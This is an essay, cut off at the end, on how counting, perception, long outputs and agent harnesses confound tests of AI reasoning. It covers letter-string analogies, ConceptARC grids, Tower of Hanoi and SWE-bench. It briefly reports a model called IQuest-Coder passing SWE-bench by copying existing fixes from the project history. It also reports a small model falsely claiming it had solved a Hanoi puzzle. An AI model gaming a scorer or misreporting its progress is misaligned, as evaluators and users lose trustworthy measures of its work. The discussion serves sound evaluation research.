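A tester who suspects that a grammar question confuses a model can drop the question and read the model's probabilities instead. Other demands are harder to remove because they are part of the problem. Letter-string analogies depend on knowing the order of the alphabet, and coloured-grid puzzles depend on making out shapes. When models fail such problems, researchers disagree about whether they can't reason by analogy or can't count and see well enough to demonstrate that ability.

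### One analogy in two alphabets

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies as a small artificial world for studying how people make analogies. In a typical problem, the string a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m because they see that the last letter moved one place forward in the alphabet. The answer i j k e also fits the example if the rule is "replace the last letter with e", but testers usually mark it wrong because that rule is less abstract.

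The same problem can be set in a made-up alphabet. Researchers have used one whose first half is x y l k w b f z t n j r q and whose second half is a h v g m u o p d i c s e. Suppose b f z t changes to b f z n, and the solver has to change p d i c in the same way. In this alphabet n comes after t, so the last letter has again moved forward one place. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. Someone who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d. The rule is the same as before, but the solver has to look up the order of the letters instead of knowing it by heart.

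A harder version uses larger steps. If q a h v changes to q a h m, the last letter has moved two places, skipping g, so k w b f should change to k w b t.

### GPT-3 and the students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet to GPT-3 and 57 university students. The problems used six kinds of change, such as adding the next letter, removing a repeated letter or sorting the letters. In the harder problems, the solver had to apply the change to a string that looked different, such as i i j j k k l l or l k j i.

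GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds. On problems that students solved half the time, GPT-3 would therefore score about 64%. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem, with a correlation of 0.70. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 could solve a broad range of analogy problems without training on them.

The ordinary alphabet appears throughout the text that models learn from, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) introduced a general way to check for this, using counterfactual tasks that change a background assumption of a task and keep the rest. For example, 15 + 26 is 41 in base 10 and 42 in base 9, where a column carries over at nine. A model with a general method for addition should do about as well in base 9, while a model with habits fitted to base 10 should do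 worse. GPT-4 and the other models they tested did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but Wu and colleagues concluded that part of the models' skill did not transfer.

In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West applied this idea to letter strings by using a made-up alphabet and larger steps between letters. GPT-3 did much worse than people on all but one kind of change.

### The drop that people did not show

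Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, and in another version replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 263 people, each of whom solved 14 problems.

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet. The models' scores fell as the alphabet became stranger and were especially low with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75% of these problems, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. On the hardest problems, neither people nor models did well with any alphabet. People solved 26% and the models between 8% and 20%, so these problems are of little use for measuring the effect of the alphabet.

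Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking which letter came after or before a given one. When shuffling had moved the letters, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time. It had no trouble with the symbols either.

The check is less conclusive for the older models. GPT-3 named the next letter correctly in only 82% of the cases where shuffling had moved the letters. If its errors were independent, GPT-3 would solve a problem requiring four such look-ups only 45% of the time, even if it always inferred the analogy correctly.

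Unequal preparation doesn't seem to explain the gap. People saw one worked example before they began, but when Lewis and Mitchell gave the models similar instructions with a worked example, the models did worse than with a shorter prompt.

### The counting defence

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier report by Lewis and Mitchell. Their argument runs as follows:

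1. Problems in a shuffled alphabet require the solver to work out the positions of letters in an unfamiliar list.
2. Working out positions requires precise counting, which language models do badly.
3. Counting is a separate ability from reasoning by analogy.
4. When GPT-4 can count by running code, it solves the problems about as well as people do.
5. So its failures without code show a weakness in counting, not an inability to reason by analogy.

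To support the claim about code, they tested 99 people on problems with steps of one place and 97 others on problems with steps of two. People clearly outperformed ordinary GPT-4, but a version that could write and run programs did not differ significantly from people (p = 0.50). Nobody told it to use code or mentioned positions, but it typically wrote a short program to number the letters. Numbering turns the example above into 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10, which makes the rule easy to see.

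The table shows how many of the ten problems of each kind GPT-4 solved with code. The numbers are calculated from the errors that Webb and colleagues list.

| Change | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| Add the next letter | 10 | 1 |
| Move the last letter forward | 10 | 9 |
| Move the first letter back | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Replace a letter that is out of place | 0 | 0 |
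| Sort the letters | 3 | 3 |

The single success in the first row's right-hand column supports the counting explanation, though ten problems are a small sample. GPT-4 used code to measure the step between letters only in the problem it solved. In the other nine, it wrongly assumed the step was one.

Code helped much less with the last two kinds of problem. Many of the errors on these problems followed a different rule that also fitted the example. In one sorting problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, which is the order of the made-up alphabet. Swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For h r q a j, however, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 (46%) followed such an alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

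The comparison between GPT-4 with and without code is itself confounded. GPT-4 without code was told to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Writing out steps gives a model more computation, which may account for part of the improvement. A third condition, in which GPT-4 wrote out its steps but could not run code, would separate the two effects.

Webb and colleagues also ruled out memorization as an explanation. GPT-4 could have seen Hodel and West's problems in training, since they were published before its training data ended. But when it could use code, GPT-4 did about as well on problems with a new, unpublished alphabet.

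### Whether the puzzle requires counting

Lewis and Mitchell argue that the solver doesn't have to count. To change p d i c to p d i s, the solver needs to see that s comes after c, not that p is the 21st letter. They deliberately tested this understanding of "next" and "previous", and GPT-4's answers about neighbouring letters suggest that it had the knowledge the simple problems require.

Webb and colleagues also point to the rules of the original puzzles. Hofstadter and Mitchell had said that no problem should depend on arithmetical facts, such as t coming eleven letters after i. If counting was never meant to be part of the test, they can fairly call it an auxiliary demand wherever a problem requires it. A step of two places arguably requires a little counting. Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems used steps of one, so the counting defence applies better to Hodel and West's problems,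 which used larger steps.

Millière and Rathkopf side more with Webb and colleagues. They accept that people may not number the letters, but argue that people still have to keep track of how many times to move forward or back. They therefore see counting as an auxiliary demand for both people and models, one that hurts people less because they can glance back at the alphabet. Webb and colleagues had similarly noted that people's skill with analogies varies greatly with how well they know the subject.

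A shared requirement can therefore be trivial for one kind of test-taker and not for another. Millière and Rathkopf suggest classifying a failure by its cause inside the system. Suppose a model solves ordinary letter-string puzzles with one mechanism that finds the rule and another that looks up letters. If shuffling the alphabet disrupts only the look-up, the failure is auxiliary. If the model instead solved the ordinary puzzles by continuing familiar sequences, with no general mechanism for finding the rule, it fails because it lacks the target ability. Answers alone can't always distinguish these cases, and outside researchers could not examine GPT-4's internal workings.

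The ability a test should measure also depends on the claim being tested. Webb and colleagues originally claimed that GPT-3 could solve new problems from a simple prompt, with no help, so Lewis and Mitchell tested models the same way. A later model's success with code supports a broader claim about analogical ability, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 had that ability when it answered directly.

### What keeps the excuse testable

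If researchers can explain away a failure just by naming a task demand, they could protect any claim about a model. When counting turns out not to be the problem, they can blame the format, then the symbols. Dentella and colleagues made a similar complaint about defences of models that failed grammar questions. Macphail's hypothesis about animal intelligence is hard to refute for the same reason.

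The excuse that a model failed because of a task demand, such as counting or seeing, is testable if researchers can show that the model also struggles with that demand in a task that does not require the target ability. They must also show that removing the demand restores performance, without giving the model the answer or the rule.

A separate test can predict how large the drop should be. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems in the ordinary alphabet and, when tested only on finding positions in a shuffled alphabet, is right 90% of the time. If each shuffled problem requires one such look-up and the errors are independent, the model should solve about 72% of the shuffled problems. A score of 40% would mean that something besides look-up errors is contributing to the drop.

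The counting defence partly meets these conditions. Other research had already found that language models count badly, so Webb and colleagues did not invent the weakness to save their conclusion. But GPT-4 answered questions about neighbouring letters almost perfectly. This weakens the defence, because counting errors should then cause almost no drop on problems with steps of one. Webb and colleagues could reply that a full problem requires several look-ups at once and that GPT-4 had to do them without writing anything down. That is plausible, but it attributes the drop to limited computation as much as to counting, and it needs its own test.

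Code may have removed more than the need to count. Converting the letters to numbers gave GPT-4 a familiar pattern, and Lewis and Mitchell had chosen unfamiliar material to avoid such patterns. But GPT-4 numbered the letters without being told that this would help, and finding a better way to represent a problem is part of what letter-string analogies test.

Counting cannot explain every drop of this kind. On the digit matrices that Hu and Frank also used, moving the gap from the last position to a random one lowered GPT-4's score from 81% to 48%, while people did no worse. Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 could identify where the gap was. Attributing the drop to the model's left-to-right writing would require showing that it also struggles to fill a gap in, say, a list of the months.

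### A grid and a rule

The grammar tests and letter strings gave researchers little more than the models' answers. Mitchell's group also had models state the rule behind each answer, and used puzzles in which the tester can change how much the model has to see.

The puzzles belong to a family that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that changes the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only basic notions of objects, number and space, which Spelke and her collaborators regard as core human knowledge. A preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 76% of one set of 100 puzzles at a low-effort setting and 88% at a high-effort one. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set.

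Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell introduced a simpler collection of 480 tasks in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), with 30 tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside or above and below. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave these tasks to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each grid either as an image or as rows of numbers, with each colour shown as a digit from 0 to 9. They had to return the new grid and state the rule in words.

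The researchers then sorted the rules into three groups. An intended rule used the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fitted the examples but used something else, and a wrong rule did not fit the examples. Pairs of judges working independently agreed on 85% of a sample of rules. The table gives the results for models that could run Python code, alongside earlier data from people, who saw images.

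| | Correct grids, digits | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, images | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | about 7% | 73% | not known |

The second column covers models given digits and people given images. All the other columns are shares of the 480 tasks.

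### Right grids from the wrong rules

In one task, the grid is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude, working with digits, took the values that appeared least often, sorted them and returned the second smallest. That rule fitted the examples and gave the correct grid. For example, both rules give 5 for a row coded 3 5 7, but for 3 7 5 the middle colour is 7 and Claude's rule still gives 5. The digits were meant only as labels, and a person looking at colours could not have made this mistake.

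If only correct grids with an intended rule counted, o3's score would drop from 75.6% to at most 55%. People's score is less certain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. It would be between 54%, if none of those rules were intended, and 68%, if all of them were. So o3's small lead over people in correct grids would probably disappear.

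A model's stated rule is imperfect evidence of how it reached its answer, since the model might solve a puzzle one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the model's grid, whether or not the grid was correct, in more than 90% of cases. But when they ran a sample of tasks three times, the rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases.

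The comparison was also not matched, because people saw colours instead of digits. They might use number tricks too if they saw digits, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing a different claim, that high scores on the digit version show humanlike abstraction. Their results do undermine that claim, whatever people would do with digits.

A rule can be good even if the puzzle's designer did not intend it. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it solves problems differently from people. They argue that what matters is whether the model's method is general. For these puzzles, a tester can check this by changing which digit stands for which colour, which would break a rule based on the digits' numerical values but not one based on shapes. In preliminary experiments on two versions of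 ARC, Beger and colleagues found signs that models had overfitted to the usual digits.

The digit version could also make a model look worse than it was. Claude without code scored 60.2%, below Gemini's 66.0%. Some of its grids were correct but in the wrong format, for example with extra brackets or commas. When the researchers accepted these, Claude rose to 72.5%, ahead of Gemini, whose score did not change.

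### Right rules and wrong grids

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. The difference was 17.7 percentage points for Gemini, 10.8 for o3 and 7.5 for Claude. In at least that share of tasks, the model found the rule but produced the wrong grid, so scoring only the grids would have underestimated its reasoning.

Beger and colleagues found that models often misjudged the size of a grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. They judged that such visual errors contributed to failures in 49% of o3's tasks, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Running code raised o3's score from 5.6% to 29.2%, and o3 often used image-processing programs to measure the grids. Claude and Gemini gained less than two percentage points each.

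The rules themselves were also much worse with images than with digits. A model that misreads the examples will have trouble finding the rule, so even the share of intended rules may underestimate how well it could reason about a grid it saw correctly. But images may also have made the puzzles harder for other reasons, and these results don't show how much of the loss came from perception.

### Seeing as the limit

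*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) reports a more direct test. The researchers had a model describe the images in words and then solve the puzzle from the descriptions. The model did significantly better this way than when it went straight from images to answer. The researchers concluded that perception, more than reasoning, was the main obstacle on puzzles of this type. Beger and colleagues cite similar findings for other visual puzzles, including Bongard problems, in which the solver must find the concept that separates two sets of pictures.

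However, describing a grid to the solver can remove some of the reasoning as well as the seeing. Calling a patch of cells "a red square inside a blue frame" identifies the objects and a relation that the rule may depend on. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* notes that even recognizing an object in these grids can require considering the context. A fairer description would list the colour and position of every cell and leave the grouping to the solver, which is roughly what the digit version does.

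Representing a grid as digits adds its own demand, because it turns a two-dimensional picture into a line of text. In a grid ten cells wide, neighboring cells in a horizontal stripe are next to each other in the text, but those in a vertical stripe are ten digits apart. A model has to reconstruct the columns before it can recognize that the two stripes have the same shape.

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, used no text. They treated each puzzle as a task of turning one image into another. They trained a vision model from scratch on ARC data alone, then trained it further on each new puzzle's examples. It solved 60.4% of the puzzles in the original ARC benchmark, close to the human average. A system can therefore do fairly well on these puzzles without language, but this one had far more practice on them than people get, and its success doesn't establish that poor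 vision holds language models back.

Whether seeing is an auxiliary demand depends on which visual skill a puzzle requires. Measuring a grid or telling cyan from blue has little to do with abstract reasoning, and a tester can supply that information without giving away the rule. Grouping cells into objects is different, because Chollet counted a grasp of objects among the abilities ARC was meant to test.

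## Tower of Hanoi and the cost of long answers

On the grid puzzles, models sometimes stated the right rule and then produced the wrong grid. A dispute that began in June 2025 concerns a similar problem in much longer answers. When a model gives a faulty list of several hundred moves, it may have failed to work out the solution, or it may have known the method and made a mistake while writing out the moves.

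The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, ordered by size with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This requires moving all the smaller disks to the spare peg, moving the largest disk to the third peg, and then moving the smaller disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. The minimum is 7 moves for three disks, 1,023 for ten, and 2ⁿ − 1 for n disks.

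### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps red and blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping them. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a simulator checked every move.

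They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its standard model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. Near that point they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

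The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. Shojaee and colleagues found this striking because following a method should take less work than devising one.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability, and an error on one move does not affect the others. The chance of a perfect list is that probability raised to the power of the number of moves. The shortest solution for ten disks has 1,023 moves, so 99.9% accuracy per move gives about a 36% chance of a perfect list, and 99.99% gives about 90%.

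| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.1% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | below 0.1% | 2% | 66% |

Adding a disk roughly squares the chance of a perfect list of moves, because the list becomes about twice as long. A graph of scores against the number of disks can therefore show a sudden collapse even if the model is equally reliable on every move.

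However, a constant error rate does not fit Apple's results. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40, which suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude solved it almost every time. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the whole ten-disk solution, so if Claude was following that solution, it failed on moves it had made correctly with ten disks.

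The assumption of independence also leaves out corrections. A model can correct a mistake in its chain of thought before it gives its final list of moves. The simulator accepted solutions longer than the minimum, so a model could also recover from a legal but unhelpful move in the list itself.

### Impossible crossings and shortened answers

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came mainly from the design of the tests. The clearest fault was in River Crossing, where Apple used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, which made the puzzle unsolvable. Every model therefore scored zero on it, regardless of ability.

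Lawsen's second objection was that the scoring program could not distinguish a model that could not solve the puzzle from one that chose not to list every move. In an outside replication, a model had written that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. Lawsen therefore asked several models for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The full list would have 32,767 moves, but the models wrote the program in under 5,000 tokens, with "very high accuracy".

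In this reply, Lawsen gave no exact scores and acknowledged running too few trials for a proper statistical test. The standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is also well known, so a model could recite it without working anything out. Producing the program is therefore better evidence that the models knew the method than that they could have found it.

An earlier version of the reply assumed that models had to write out the complete list of moves at every step of their reasoning. They would then run out of tokens at about seven disks, which seemed to explain the collapse. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this on large puzzles. At Lawsen's corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit of 64,000. Puzzles would exceed the limit only from thirteen disks up.

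Lawsen accepted that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. But stopping early would leave an incomplete list of correct moves, whereas the models Apple tested made wrong moves, often in the first fifth of the solution.

*BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt at the seven-disk puzzle, which takes at least 127 moves to solve, by Qwen3-4B, a small model run without a thinking mode. Its first 22 moves were correct. It then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3, made further invalid moves, and stated at move 63 that all the disks had reached the target peg.

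In a revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They noted that most models had already failed River Crossing at three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. To test whether random token sampling caused the errors, they also had R1 always pick the most probable token. R1 then scored zero at eight disks, compared with 18.2% with random sampling.

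### Reruns with shorter answers and a visible board

If long answers are the problem, a model should do better when it can give the solution in stages. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks upward. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks upward and often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

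This result favours Apple's explanation over one based on output limits. It doesn't rule out accumulated slips, because an error at any stage made the whole solution fail.

On River Crossing, the same researchers tested only solvable puzzles and got the opposite result. Gemini solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did much worse with four or five pairs and a boat for three, because few sequences of crossings work and each leaves little room for error. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the puzzle on which accuracy had collapsed in Apple's tests. The comparison is rough because the model was different and each setting had only ten trials, but evidently not all reasoning models fail early on River Crossing.

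Another possible demand is remembering where the disks are. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 attempt the puzzle with software that tracked the disks, showed the new position after each move and blocked illegal moves. The models collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They tended to return to earlier positions and repeat the same moves.

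Forgotten positions and illegal moves cannot explain those loops. A model that loops while it can see the board seems to lack a plan, or to have lost it. However, the researchers ran each condition only once. The models also had to read a growing history of their own unsuccessful moves, which may have made them more likely to repeat themselves.

### Planning and execution

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They argue that the models Apple tested already had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but later failed to execute it. This would explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help.

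To test execution alone, they gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. If "apple" is 30 and "chair" is −12, the total after those two words is 18. The words determined which numbers to add, so the model did not have to plan.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when they received one word per turn and had to answer without a chain of thought, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through turn 15. If errors were independent and accuracy stayed at p per step, a model would have a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A model that drops below 50% within 15 turns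 must therefore have become much less accurate than it was on the first step.

Sinha and colleagues found one cause by editing the record of the model's earlier answers. When they inserted more wrong totals, the model made more mistakes at turn 100, even though the record was the same length. They call this self-conditioning. Larger models performed better with long records but were still affected by errors in them. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were not affected by these errors, perhaps because they worked out each new answer without referring to earlier ones.

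They also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column is calculated from their figures, assuming that errors are independent.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 and Gemini differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step, but GPT-5 could handle a task 18 times as long. These figures don't apply directly to the Tower of Hanoi, because each position of the disks depends on the moves before it, while a model can add numbers in any order or in groups.

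### Errors with a shared cause

Raju and Netrapalli (*A Model of Errors in Transformers*, 2026) looked for a better formula than one that assumes independent errors. In their account, a model attends slightly too much to irrelevant tokens, which causes small distortions that build up as the text grows. The model writes a wrong token only when the total distortion passes a threshold. The errors are correlated because the same imperfect weights produce all of them.

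Their formula has two adjustable numbers, one for the noise per token and one, q, for the number of ways in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task and r is the noise rate. If a model completes 100 steps half the time, then under this formula it would complete 50 steps 94% of the time and 200 steps 16% of the time. With independent errors, the figures would be 71% and 25%. Accuracy under the formula stays high for longer and then falls more steeply than it would with independent errors, which is closer to the collapse that Apple reported.

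To test this on the Tower of Hanoi, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 for the first part of the ten-disk solution. They numbered the disks in a random order so that the models could not reproduce a memorised list, and gave them a rule for choosing which disk to move. The position of the last 1 in the move's binary number, counted from the right, gives the disk's rank from smallest to largest. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

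Accuracy still fell sharply as the list grew longer, and the formula fitted the decline. Raju and Netrapalli concluded that accumulated noise, rather than a failure of reasoning, caused it. The fit is only indirect evidence, since other processes could produce a similar curve. They found more direct support in multiplication, where a prompt that labelled each digit with its place value raised Flash's accuracy above Pro's with an ordinary prompt. The labels made it easier to find the right digit but did none of the multiplication.

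### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a thinking mode, and asked it for one move per call. Each call contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. Software discarded long or badly formatted answers and repeated each call until one answer had three more votes than any other.

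Without voting, a model that is right on 99.9% of calls has practically no chance of completing a million moves correctly. With this voting rule and independent errors, a wrong answer wins a given vote about once in a billion times, so the whole solution succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Real errors were not fully independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting, but the system made no mistakes.

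The error rate per move hardly changed as the researchers added disks, so individual moves do not get harder in larger puzzles. This is strong evidence that a model can fail on a long list of moves even though it can execute each one. It provides little evidence about planning, because the researchers supplied the strategy.

Su and colleagues had also shown their models the current position, yet those models did badly. Meyerson's system differed by supplying the strategy, removing the history and using voting. Testing these changes one at a time would show how much of the earlier failure came from planning. *LEAD* (2026) has models report both a move and the resulting position, so researchers can distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the board.

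### When execution is part of the ability

If a tester claims that a score shows whether a model can find a method for solving the puzzle, writing out 1,023 moves without a mistake is an auxiliary demand. The tester could instead ask for the next move from randomly chosen positions, which requires the method but not a long answer. Asking for a program also shortens the answer, but makes it easier for the model to recite a memorized solution.

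If the claim is that a model can follow a long procedure unsupervised, reliable execution is the ability to measure. A company that has a model update a thousand accounts needs every update to be correct, not just a correct explanation of the procedure. If the setup uses voting or an external record of the current state, the score applies to the model and those aids together.

Shojaee and colleagues counted keeping track of the disks and following the rules as part of what they wanted to measure, so they objected to letting models write code, much as a mathematics teacher might not allow software in an exam on integration. Their results support the claim that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures. They are weaker evidence for the broader claim that the models could not reason beyond a certain level of complexity. Models failed when given the algorithm,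 which suggests that execution was an obstacle, but some models also looped when the board was visible, which suggests that they had trouble with planning too.

### Models of 2026

It is an open question how well the strongest models of 2026 perform on these puzzles. Researchers still use the Tower of Hanoi, and *Lost in Context* (2026) includes it in a study of how long texts affect models' behavior. But even Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested models from 2025.

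The number of disks is also a poor measure of progress. If errors are independent, a model that halves its error rate can handle only about one more disk, and going from eight disks to twelve requires cutting the error rate sixteenfold. A small increase in the number of disks at which accuracy collapses could therefore reflect a large gain in reliability.

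## Agent tests: tools, memory and computing budget

A harness, or scaffold, is the software that runs a model through a task, such as the voting system that Meyerson used for the Tower of Hanoi. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps by using tools. Every test of an agent needs a harness, and researchers disagree about how much of the agent's score to credit to the model.

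### How an agent test runs

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems, is a typical agent test. Each problem gives the agent a software project and a description of a fault that someone reported in it. A run usually goes like this:

1. The tester puts a copy of the project on an isolated computer.
2. The harness sends the model its instructions, the description of the fault and a list of tools, such as a command line.
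3. The model writes a command, and the harness runs it and returns the output.
4. The model reads the output and writes another command, until it submits a repair or uses up its budget of tokens.
5. A scoring program tests the repaired code.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the harness has to shorten the record of earlier steps. It can delete the oldest text or have the model replace it with a summary, which is called compaction. Each part of the setup can raise or lower the score.

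| Part | How it can lower the score | How it can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Omit a rule that the scorer applies | Suggest a strategy |
| Tools | Lack something the task requires | Do part of the reasoning |
| Memory | Lose what the model has found out | Keep a more exact record than a person could |
| Attempts | Turn one slip into a failure | Reward lucky guesses |
| Budget | End the run too early | Exceed what any user would spend |
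| Scorer | Reject a correct answer | Accept a trick as a solution |

Scorers have wrongly failed agents and wrongly passed them. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, mentions scoring code that rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes wrong passes on SWE-bench. The test computer held the project's complete history, including later changes, and a model called IQuest-Coder copied existing repairs from it.

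### The same model in different harnesses

*Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points, and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice questions, Epoch's changes to the prompt and sampling settings moved one model's score only between 74% and 80%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

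OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, saying that test material had leaked into models' training data (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). This contamination could make all the scores too high, but it doesn't easily explain why the same model scores differently in two harnesses.

A model's score can depend partly on which company runs it. Epoch tested open models through several hosting companies and counted error messages and cut-off answers as failures. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some companies and below 40% through others. Reading the test questions would not reveal this demand, because it comes from outside the test.

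Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that a harness often changes different models' scores by different amounts, so testers can't correct for it by adjusting every score equally. They used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models on a range of agent benchmarks, often with both a general harness and one built for the benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialized harness made every model more accurate. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, it helped some models and hurt others. On most of the benchmarks, the ranking of the models changed with the harness.

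Gundlach and colleagues also calculated that harnesses explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after allowing for cost and differences between benchmarks. They call the analysis a first pass. Most of the harnesses ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the harness's effect from the benchmark's. A different general harness could also have changed the result.

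Elaborate harnesses don't always help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model should complete with a given probability. METR usually measures the 50% horizon with its own simple harnesses. The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objected that these are almost certainly worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products, Claude Code and Codex, and so miss much of the progress that users noticed.

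METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a plain loop of actions and results. When METR repeatedly resampled the data, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time, which is close to chance. GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in METR's own Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate possible actions. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, even though no user was present.

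### What a model may remember in ARC-AGI-3

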